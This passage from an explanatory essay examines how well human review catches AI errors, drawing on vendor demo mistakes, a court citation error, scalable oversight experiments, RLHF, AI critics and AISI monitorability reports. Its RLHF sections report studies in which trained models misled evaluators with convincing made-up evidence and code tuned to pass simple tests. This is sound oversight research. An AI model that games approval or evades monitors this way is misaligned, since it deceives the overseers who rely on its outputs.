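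Some of the corrections were no better sourced. According to McGraw Hill's article for business students, experts consider cheddar the world's most popular cheese, but the economist Andrew Novakovic had guessed it was a fresh cheese such as paneer. Within days of the complaint, Ivanova found that Google's search results described the 50 to 60 percent figure as inaccurate and mentioned the advertisement. The same search could have supported the claim a week earlier.

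A reviewer could not have proved the number false, because reliable world figures were not available. But failing to find who had measured it was reason enough to leave it out, and Google eventually removed it.

### A check that lawyers made, and what it missed

None of the vendors has described a human check that missed an error in a demonstration. However, a lawyer for Anthropic has stated under penalty of perjury that a human check missed an error in a court document.

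In 2025, Anthropic and the music publishers suing it in *Concord v. Anthropic* disagreed about how many records of conversations with its Claude model the company had to hand over. Anthropic data scientist Olivia Chen argued for 1 million in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal* (2025). Chen wrote that statisticians widely accept a 25 percent relative margin of error for very rare events. A footnote cited an article in *The American Statistician* with the correct link but the wrong title and authors.

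Dukanovic (2025) explained in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* that a colleague at the law firm Latham & Watkins had found the article with a Google search. Dukanovic then gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but an inaccurate title and the wrong authors.

The legal team then clicked the link, reviewed the article, checked that it supported Chen's statement and corrected the volume and page numbers. They still did not notice the wrong title and authors. They also missed two smaller errors introduced by the formatting: a wrong title for a Penn State web page and an extra word in the name of an environmental consultancy.

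The correct title was on the page the team opened. They may have missed it because they were checking whether the article supported Chen's argument, much as the radiologists looking for lung nodules missed the gorilla. The mistake was easy to see once someone questioned the citation. Anthropic's opponents raised it at a hearing about two weeks after the filing. Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?* reports that one of Anthropic's lawyers quickly pulled up the declaration and suggested that the study was real but the authors' names were wrong.

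Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen doubted this account, writing in an order quoted by Libertarian Guide that it was "not clear how such an error" could have survived a manual check by a human. She struck the paragraph and found that the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic’s Olivia Chen’s declaration* (2025). Experiments on inattention make the lawyers' account more believable than the judge suggested, but their account comes from the side that made the mistake and omits how long the check took.

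The two sides also disagreed about whether the real article, which recommends a margin of error between 10 and 50 percent, supported Chen. Dukanovic considered that range consistent with 25 percent, but Concord Music Group's *Publishers’ Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) objected that a range does not make 25 percent a settled standard.

The publishers' objection is a good one, because the choice of margin greatly affects the result. The required sample is n = Z²(1 − p) / (p × E²), where Z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, p is the share of conversations that contain the event, and E is the relative margin of error. With Chen's p of 0.01 percent:

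- a 10 percent margin requires about 3.84 million records;
- a 25 percent margin requires 614,595, the figure Chen gave;
- a 50 percent margin requires about 154,000.

The article is real, relevant and compatible with Chen's claim, but it does not establish that claim.

### How often do AI citations support the claim?

AI research tools often cite pages that are relevant but do not support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports with citations, then tested whether each link opened, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the specific facts. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent of pages were on topic. But the share of citations that supported the facts ranged from 39 to 77 percent, depending on the model.

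Longer research made the citations less accurate. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score on the factual test fell from 79 to 17 percent and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80 to 58 percent. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92 percent, so a reviewer who only glanced at the cited pages would have seen no decline.

These models are no longer the newest, and the scoring was strict. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. A language model judged the results and counted uncertain cases as failures.

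Other studies give different rates because they measure different things. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examines real conversations with four chatbots as well as controlled tests. The citation directly after a claim supported it in 30 to 46 percent of cases, but many of the other claims had support elsewhere in the search results. For at least 15 to 20 percent of claims, the researchers found no support in any page they checked. About 1 to 2 percent of the cited links were hallucinated, compared with 3 to 13 percent in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). That paper also describes an earlier benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78 to 94 percent.

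A page can also support a claim and still be a bad source, as with Gouda. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), experts reviewed a government-funded service that answered questions about the European Union before a referendum. They objected to a cited source in more than a third of the answers based on web searches, usually because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. Answer quality did not reliably predict source quality.

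### Do people open the links?

Most people say they check AI answers at least some of the time. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American users of AI. Of these, 39 said they never verified its answers and 14 said they always did. But when Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, for *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, the students seldom opened the sources. The click rate was highest for ChatGPT, at about 12 percent. The students were still mostly satisfied with the answers. A group this small can only suggest how people behave.

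Researchers often trust references too. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 39 of 94 authors said they pasted in references without checking them, and about three-quarters of 30 peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. Reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) tended to assume citations were right until something made them suspicious.

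Sources can nevertheless help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult questions along with a language model's answers. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones.

Whether people check may depend on how much work it takes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this with 731 people in five experiments. Participants had to choose the correct exit from a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was usually right about 80 percent of the time. In some versions the AI also showed its route, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

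- On easy and medium mazes, highlighting the route did not clearly reduce the number of wrong suggestions people accepted. On the hardest mazes, where finding the exit alone took much more effort, it did.
- Written directions such as "left, up, right" worked no better than a suggestion with no explanation, because people had to trace them through the maze.
- When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, the 15 people who saw that version accepted no wrong suggestions.
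- People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

The screen showed everything needed to check a route, but a reviewer of Bard's answer had to look elsewhere. Still, the results suggest that adding a link to an AI's answer may not help much if the reader must search a long document for the relevant line.

A lookup costs a vendor little compared with a public error. If a claim has a 3 percent chance of being wrong and a lookup catches 80 percent of errors, each lookup prevents an average of 0.024 errors. At $15 of staff time per lookup, checking pays off if a published error costs the company more than $625. But unlike the maze players, who kept their own bonuses, an employee who does the lookup mostly saves the company's money.

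## What do these cases show about human supervision of AI?

Many plans for keeping AI safe rely on people approving what it does. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people oversee high-risk systems and be able to detect anomalies, and Naito calls human review a "load-bearing premise" of AI governance. The errors in vendors' demonstrations seem to undermine that premise, by the following argument:

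1. Vendors had a strong motive to show correct answers.
2. They had time to inspect the answers before publishing them.
3. Most of the facts were easy to check.
4. They published wrong answers anyway.
5. So human approval is weak evidence that an AI's output is correct.
6. Approval is even weaker evidence when the work is hard to judge.

The first three steps are mostly true. Vendors wanted to avoid embarrassment, but they also wanted an impressive answer by a fixed date, and those aims can conflict. Microsoft had only about a day to read Bing's recorded answers, and OpenAI's staff drew some of the GPT-5 charts overnight. Most of the facts took minutes to look up, but a hurried search might have seemed to confirm the claims about the telescope and Gouda.

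The fourth step is true but ambiguous. No vendor has disclosed whether anyone checked the answers that turned out to be wrong in the eight demonstrations with clear mistakes. If nobody did, we can't learn from these cases how well people spot errors when they look. But customers, regulators and even a company's own managers often know only that someone approved an output, not what that person checked. The fifth step therefore holds for a company's decision to release something, but it doesn't follow for the judgment of someone who has looked up every fact.

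The value of an approval depends on how much more often the reviewer approves correct outputs than wrong ones. Suppose 10 percent of outputs are wrong and a reviewer approves 97 percent of the correct ones. If the reviewer approves 20 percent of the wrong ones, about 2.2 percent of the approved outputs are wrong. If the reviewer approves 60 percent of the wrong ones, the figure is about 6.4 percent, and without any review, it is 10 percent. The demonstrations cannot show which of these rates is closest to the truth at any vendor.

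The sixth step needs separate evidence, because none of the demonstrations involved work that was very hard to judge. A company might also assign harder work to better reviewers and give them more time.

### Not checking and not being able to tell

The people who approved the answers in these demonstrations could have found the errors by checking a document, running a search or making a phone call, but they did not. Research on scalable oversight mainly addresses a different problem, which is work that reviewers cannot judge even when they try.

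*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives an example from AI safety research in which a person must decide how relevant an experiment is to whether a new AI agent is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. No reference work contains the answer, and experts may disagree. Many proposed methods break a hard question into smaller ones, but this helps only if people can judge the smaller questions more easily. It is not yet known whether they can in this kind of research.

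*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a mathematical treatment of people questioning an AI, similarly uses separate rates for how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Let *u* be the chance that a reviewer skips or botches the check, and *a* the chance that a properly done check misses the error. If a skipped or botched check never exposes an error, the reviewer misses a share *u* + (1 − *u*) × *a* of errors. The figures below are invented.

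| | Easy fact, careless reviewer | Hard judgment, careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Check skipped or botched (*u*) | 50% | 10% |
| Proper check fails to expose the error (*a*) | 5% | 60% |
| Errors missed | 52.5% | 64% |
| Errors missed if *u* is halved | 28.8% | 62% |

Making the reviewer more diligent nearly halves how often they miss an error in the easy fact, but hardly changes how often they miss one in the hard judgment. A vendor could have prevented most of the known errors by assigning someone to look up each claim, but this would help little where the reviewer cannot follow the work.

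The sixth step of the argument is therefore not always true. Approval of hard work is weaker evidence only if the added difficulty outweighs any extra care the reviewer takes. With *u* at 10 percent and *a* at 30 percent, the careful reviewer of hard work would miss 37 percent of errors, fewer than the careless reviewer of easy facts.

### Testing supervision of a more capable system

Studying how people supervise a system that knows more than they do is difficult because someone has to know whether they succeeded. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) addressed this with sandwiching, a design Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts grade the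 results only at the end. The non-experts stand in for future supervisors of very capable AI, and the experts' grading reveals mistakes those supervisors would miss.

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried a simplified version in which people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant. One group answered exam questions from many academic and professional subjects. Another had five minutes to answer a question about a short story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

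| Correct answers | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the assistant did better together than either did alone, even though the assistant was often wrong and nobody had taught the people how to question it. This is encouraging for scalable oversight. But when the four people's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent, it was right only 81 percent of the time on the exam questions and 88 percent on the stories. Participants sometimes accepted false claims from the assistant that sounded confident and plausible, because they had limited knowledge of the subject and limited ways to check.

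The experiment was small, with five people in each group, and the researchers left out the best performer in each because that person did better alone than the model. Participants were also told the right answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. Someone supervising a system on problems with no known answers would not have that feedback.

Later researchers tested AI critics and debates between models, with some success, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study of four oversight games in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production. It also found no research on how people could oversee very large volumes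 of AI output, such as code and experiments from automated AI research. The demonstrations are more relevant to this problem of volume, since a person faced with thousands of outputs may fail to check even the easy ones.

### When approval becomes the reward

An error in an advertisement misleads the people who see it. If a developer trains a model on human approval, an error that reviewers miss can also affect the model's later answers.

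In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare sample answers. Developers train a reward model to predict those ratings, then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. This procedure never rewards correctness directly, so a wrong answer earns the same reward as a correct one if it wins the same approval.

Suppose a model in training gets one point each time a person approves its answer, and people approve 95 percent of correct answers, 60 percent of subtly wrong ones, 30 percent of admissions of ignorance and 10 percent of obviously wrong ones. If the model can work out the correct answer, giving it scores 0.95 points on average, so training favors the truth. If it cannot, a subtly wrong answer scores 0.6 points, twice as much as admitting ignorance, so training favors convincing errors. Launch staff who discard only the obvious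 mistakes also leave subtle ones in the demonstration, but training repeats this selection many thousands of times and changes the model itself.

Mitchell and colleagues describe how tired reviewers could make this worse. If a developer counts their hasty approvals as successes, training may favor confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are easy to skim and encourage people to check less. They present this feedback loop as a risk, not a measured effect.

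### An experiment on convincing errors

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. They trained small models that are now several generations old.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and could consult the passage. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions, and they did not know whether an answer came from the model before or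 after RLHF.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| | Wrong answers accepted, before → after RLHF | All decisions that were mistaken, before → after RLHF |
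|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The first column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The models' accuracy barely improved, but people approved their answers more often. In the reading task with the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if they had tossed a coin.

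Carelessness does not seem to explain the change. Evaluators used the full three minutes for the reading task both before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence more convincing. Its programs were harder to read but better at passing simple tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the earlier model's program.

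These evaluators were less able to judge than the people who approved Bard's answer, mainly because of the time limit. Other readers, who had no time limit, had supplied the correct answers to the reading questions.

### Problems with the experiment

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll tried to build on this work but found serious flaws in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). During training on the reading task, the software cut off each story so early that the model did not receive enough text to determine the answer to 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The reward model received none of the story. When Chandna and the others reran the training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

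They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and they saw no sign of the model earning more reward while becoming less accurate. They didn't see that problem either when they kept the newer model but cut the story as before, though accuracy then hardly rose above chance. So the original result may have depended on the older model or other details, as well as on the missing text.

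The rerun covered only one of the three setups and had no human evaluators. In the programming task, the software had cut off about 30 percent of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and the others did not repeat that training. According to their post, Wen's team replied that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators cannot see or check everything either. But the original paper did not mention the cuts and presented its setup as standard practice.

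Wen and colleagues showed that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but it is unclear whether normal training would produce such models. The model was missing most of the story, so it could rarely work out the right answer and could earn reward mainly by sounding convincing. A developer can easily avoid that by supplying the full text. The same situation could still arise if a problem is too hard for the model, but the experiment did not test that.

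Later work supports the general concern. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), in which AI judges supplied the reward, concludes that the danger is greatest near the limit of a model's ability, where the model is often wrong, and that larger or more varied judges do not remove it. According to *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect rating from evaluators by 48 percent, to more than 80 percent. It also increased misleading language, including vague qualifiers, unverified claims and true statements that create a false impression. Chandna and the others also accept that rewarding approval can encourage models to mislead people, and note that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback.

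People's ratings can be unstable even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and explain their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, and participants failed to report the switch 91 percent of the time. One praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate" despite its factual errors. Participants made their original choices before the switch, so the result does not mean that 91 percent of ratings are wrong.

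In a separate test, Wu reversed some of the ratings used to train reward models. With 10 percent reversed, a standard measure of accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who relied on that measure might not notice the reversals. Reversing ratings for the answers that were hardest to tell apart did much more damage than reversing the same share of clear-cut ones, and subtle errors are likely to fall into the hard group.

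### Is a marketing error relevant to safety?

A marketing team looks for an output worth showing, while a safety team searches for failures, often with many test runs and automated monitors. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, based a May 2026 report on 25 expert interviews and a literature review. The report's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, concludes that existing oversight methods largely work well for current systems. An advertisement that names the wrong telescope is little reason to doubt that conclusion.

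People outside safety teams also supervise AI. Employees approve code written by agents, and users approve commands on their own computers. They usually want the task finished, as a launch team wants its video finished, and may have no training in finding faults. The demonstrations are better evidence about this everyday supervision than about specialist safety testing.

A false statistic about Gouda harms almost nobody, so a vendor might reasonably spend little effort on checking it. People do report checking important work more carefully, but paying students for right answers and fining them for wrong ones only modestly reduced the Moses illusion, and errors have also passed double-checks in hospitals. Naito gives the example of the World Health Organization pausing part of a major hydroxychloroquine trial in 2020 because of a paper whose data nobody could verify. The journal later retracted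 the paper. High stakes did not ensure an adequate check before publication, though reviewers may have been unable to detect the problem without the underlying data.

Stakes can also vary within one piece of work. Microsoft's presentation included a description of a cozy bar and a summary that misreported Gap's forecast decline in sales as growth. A reviewer who treated the whole presentation as harmless publicity would have missed the one answer that could have cost an investor money.

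Eight errors are too few to show how often human review fails. Estimates of that rate have to come from experiments, whose participants usually have little at stake. The demonstrations add evidence that errors also get through when a company's reputation depends on the result, so a motivated company's approval does not guarantee a correct answer.

### Work that outsiders never see

Outsiders corrected most of the known errors within days. This suggests that publication is a useful safeguard, and that a vendor's internal review does not have to catch everything. The safeguard depends on a large audience that includes someone who knows the subject, and on the vendor's willingness to respond.

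Unlike these demonstrations, much AI work is never shown to the public. An agent may change a company's private code, summarize confidential records or write an internal report that only one manager reads. The ratings that developers use for training are usually private too. If the first reviewer misses an error, others may not look for it until it causes harm.

An organization's own records may not reveal the problem either. Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they detect, while the number they miss can grow unseen. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs a month and reviewers have just enough time to examine them all. If 2 percent of the outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, they find 160 and miss 40. If the volume doubles but the reviewers' time does not, they can examine only half of the outputs. They still find 160 errors, so a manager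 who counts only those would see no change, but the number missed rises from 40 to 240.

Companies increasingly use AI monitors to watch AI agents because people cannot review everything the agents do. These monitors examine an agent's actions and often its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI report from December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make the most advanced models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's accompanying article, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), explains that oversight matters more because developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models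 will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable, though its measures are indirect.

Anyone could find the errors in Bing's demonstration by opening Gap's report, but a supervisor of a less transparent agent may have no equivalent document to check. AISI warned in May that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed, because developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

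## Which ways of checking catch more errors?

Human reviewers can catch more errors with help from an AI critic. OpenAI tested two early versions of this, in 2022 and 2024, with models that are now several generations old.

### Training a model to find faults

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to critique short summaries of stories and articles. The model learned to imitate critiques that people had written of its summaries. It also learned to predict which critiques people would find helpful, so that it could rank its own.

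They then asked people to look for flaws in summaries, some of which other people had written to contain a subtle flaw. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27 percent of the time on their own and 45 percent of the time when they also saw eight critiques from the model. They took about as long either way, and about the same share of their critiques were valid (73 percent alone, 71 percent with help).

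In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because the raters already knew about a bug in the code, they could reward a critique for finding it and not just for sounding convincing.

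CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated "flawless." When it reported a problem, someone reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24 percent of those cases the reviewer confirmed a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, a second person gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers.

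The critic had already picked out the answers that looked suspicious, so these percentages don't directly measure how much it helped. About three-quarters of its reports also did not lower the rating much. CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did, but people working with it reported fewer of them than it did alone and caught about as many real bugs.

### What newer critics catch

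Many recent tests involve research papers, because conferences and journals have started to use AI reviewers. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* how the AAAI-26 conference used AI to review 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 a paper. They also tested the system on papers with planted errors.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) tests an AI checker on errors in AI papers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) compares general-purpose models with two commercial tools on ten psychology papers with planted errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems on astrophysics and machine-learning papers.

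| Test | Planted errors | Caught by the best system | Wrong objections, as a share of that system's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| *To Err Is Human* | 90 | 60% | 17% |
| Biswas and colleagues | 783 | 64% | Not reported |
| Litvak | 100 | 71% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 | 71% | 3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 | 81% | 13% |

The errors differed in difficulty, so the rows do not rank the systems. The last column is a share of objections, not of correct statements, so it is not a false-alarm rate. Zubeldia and colleagues counted only clearly false objections, as judged by AI or automatic checks.

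Claude Code, a coding agent, caught 29 percent of the astrophysics errors when Zubeldia and colleagues asked it in one sentence to write a referee report, and 61 percent when they gave it detailed instructions. With the short request, it wrote no scripts to check calculations, although it could have. Even with the detailed instructions, it never opened a cited paper. A system that had to retrieve the cited papers caught 47 percent of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 27 percent for Claude Code. The retrieval system had no such advantage in machine learning, where the models seemed to have better knowledge of the literature. A vendor that wants its critic to look up every claim should build the lookup into the process instead of leaving it to the model.

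Missing information is harder to catch than a wrong statement. Every system missed the same seven of Litvak's 100 errors, and all seven were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Gemini's film-camera advice similarly failed to mention the need for a darkroom.

### The cost of reading the critiques

Pooling all the systems' findings raised the number of errors caught in Litvak's test from 71 to 93. But the 11 systems in the main comparison made 3,641 comments on ten papers, and someone would have to decide which were right.

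In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. At that pace, an expert would need about eight hours to judge the 51 comments the best system in Litvak's test made on an average paper, although the review itself cost only 30 cents. In Kim and Yoon's study, the best AI reviewer scored 60 percent on a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, compared with 48 percent for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. However, the criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped 21 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for two human reviewers.

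Such overlap weakens a panel of AI judges. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes nine judges from seven model families whose votes were worth only about two independent ones. Pooling critics' lists of errors differs from voting because the combined list keeps errors that only one critic finds, along with every false alarm.

Giving reviewers help can also slow them down. In a randomized trial described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), programmers took longer to review code when they could see AI-written fixes, because they felt responsible for checking the fixes too. Hiding the fixes until a reviewer asked for them removed the delay.

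### Errors that critics miss

Critics find familiar types of errors more easily than errors that take special knowledge to spot. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small code review experiments in which Claude caught all five textbook bugs in every run. Its detection rate for bugs that required knowledge of a particular field ranged from 0 to 100 percent. One function used the wrong method to estimate rates between known values. In all five reviews, Claude raised a different issue instead and declared the code correct.

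*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found much lower detection rates with two older models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. The models caught 12 percent of 145 errors planted in conference papers, and 22 percent after a one-sentence instruction to cross-check the numbers and figures. When they could see the figures, they caught fewer errors and gave the papers higher scores. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway.

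These models are well behind the best ones in the other tests, so their detection rates are weak evidence of how well current critics would do. But the results are a reason not to assume that a model will notice a misdrawn bar like those in OpenAI's GPT-5 charts. A vendor could test its critic on a few charts with deliberate mistakes.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

An assistant can also help by finding evidence and leaving the judgment to a person. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Their AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

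The AI got 87.7 percent of the sentences right, while the majority vote of several people got 80.6 percent right. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, people were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Using people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

The researchers then gave new groups of people different parts of the AI's output for the low-confidence sentences. The percentages below are for individuals, not majority votes.

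| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (not a significant change) |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two opposing arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

Seeing the AI's verdict and reasoning helped people most when the verdict was right, but it also led them to accept the AI's mistakes. Seeing only the evidence helped without causing this over-reliance. Overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent when several people voted after seeing the evidence and the AI decided the sentences it was confident about.

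The benefit did not last into a later round, when the raters had more practice. Individuals working without help now judged 82.7 percent of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1 percent. Evidence no longer helped them significantly with the low-confidence sentences, and the full output with a verdict and confidence score made them less accurate. An experienced fact-checker may therefore gain little from an assistant that helps a beginner.

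Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found more over-reliance in a larger set of tasks, including judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe. They collected answers from 416 people on 3,957 items and used the majority answer of three people for each item. One form of help showed up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. Another divided the task into parts and filled in the answers the AI was confident about.

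| | Three possible answers | Task divided into parts |
|---|---|---|
| All items: people alone → with help | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Items the AI got wrong: people alone → with help | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors, which matters more for a reviewer whose job is to catch them. The comparison was not randomized, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. Shi and colleagues tried 260 ways of choosing between human and AI answers. On average, these did slightly worse than using whichever source was more accurate, so the gain at Google DeepMind may not carry over to other tasks.

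The two opposing arguments in the Google DeepMind experiment were a simple form of *debate*, in which models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Each side made its case once, without replying to the other. The arguments neither helped nor hurt, and people did significantly better with evidence alone. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the arguments, and note that in earlier research debate helped only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Debate might be useful when a judge cannot read a long document, but it would add little for someone who can open Gap's report.

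### Changing the reviewer's task

Reviewers can also write down their own answer before seeing the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which requirements like this reduced over-reliance. The method suits questions with one answer, such as Gap's operating margin or the setting that enlarges text in Windows. It is less useful for Bard's question, because a reviewer asked for discoveries from the Webb telescope would probably list different ones and still have to check Bard's.

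Checking one claim at a time makes it harder to approve an answer just because it seems right as a whole. The best evidence for this comes from models, not people. When Liu and Gao gave models false assurances from a code analyzer, the most promising instruction to be skeptical failed on new code. One model's accuracy rose by 12 percentage points when it checked each of the analyzer's notes in a separate step and was then shown which ones were false. A second model gained about half as much, but that gain was not statistically significant.

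Dividing the work may help people less if the AI has already filled in the answers. In Shi and colleagues' study, the AI had answered 96 percent of the parts in one set of questions about different cultures, so people mostly reviewed its work. A launch reviewer would do better to start with a list of claims and a blank space beside each for a source.

Vendors could also plant errors for reviewers to find, much as airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and then tells screeners whether they spotted the weapons. Planted errors would counteract the prevalence effect by making errors less rare and would give reviewers feedback, but they might also cause more false alarms, as happened in the laboratory.

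Vendors can also plant errors to measure how good a review is. Suppose a vendor plants 20 errors in a set of scripts and a reviewer finds 14 of them, along with seven real ones. The detection rate is about 70 percent, which suggests that there were about ten real errors and three remain. But with only 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 85 percent. Unlike comparing two reviewers' lists, this method can reveal errors that nobody on the team can recognize, if some of the planted errors are of that kind.

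Making realistic errors takes work. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly all of the errors. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to confirm that a critic missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts. A vendor would also need a reliable way to remove every planted error before publication.

Rotating reviewers is a proposed remedy for habituation. Yu and colleagues recommend limiting how much of an agent's code any one person reviews and checking long runs of approvals a second time. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotation, along with deliberate pauses that make people think. Neither paper tests rotation. It might help if habituation explains the rising approvals, but not if better code or a growing backlog does. A new reviewer would also know less about the project.

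An outside specialist can supply knowledge that the whole team lacks. Specialists and AI critics also tend to notice different things. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human and AI reviewers flagged largely different paragraphs. Biswas and colleagues surveyed AAAI-26 reviewers and senior committee members. Of those who answered, 47 percent agreed that the AI review raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49 percent agreed that it missed points a person would probably have caught.

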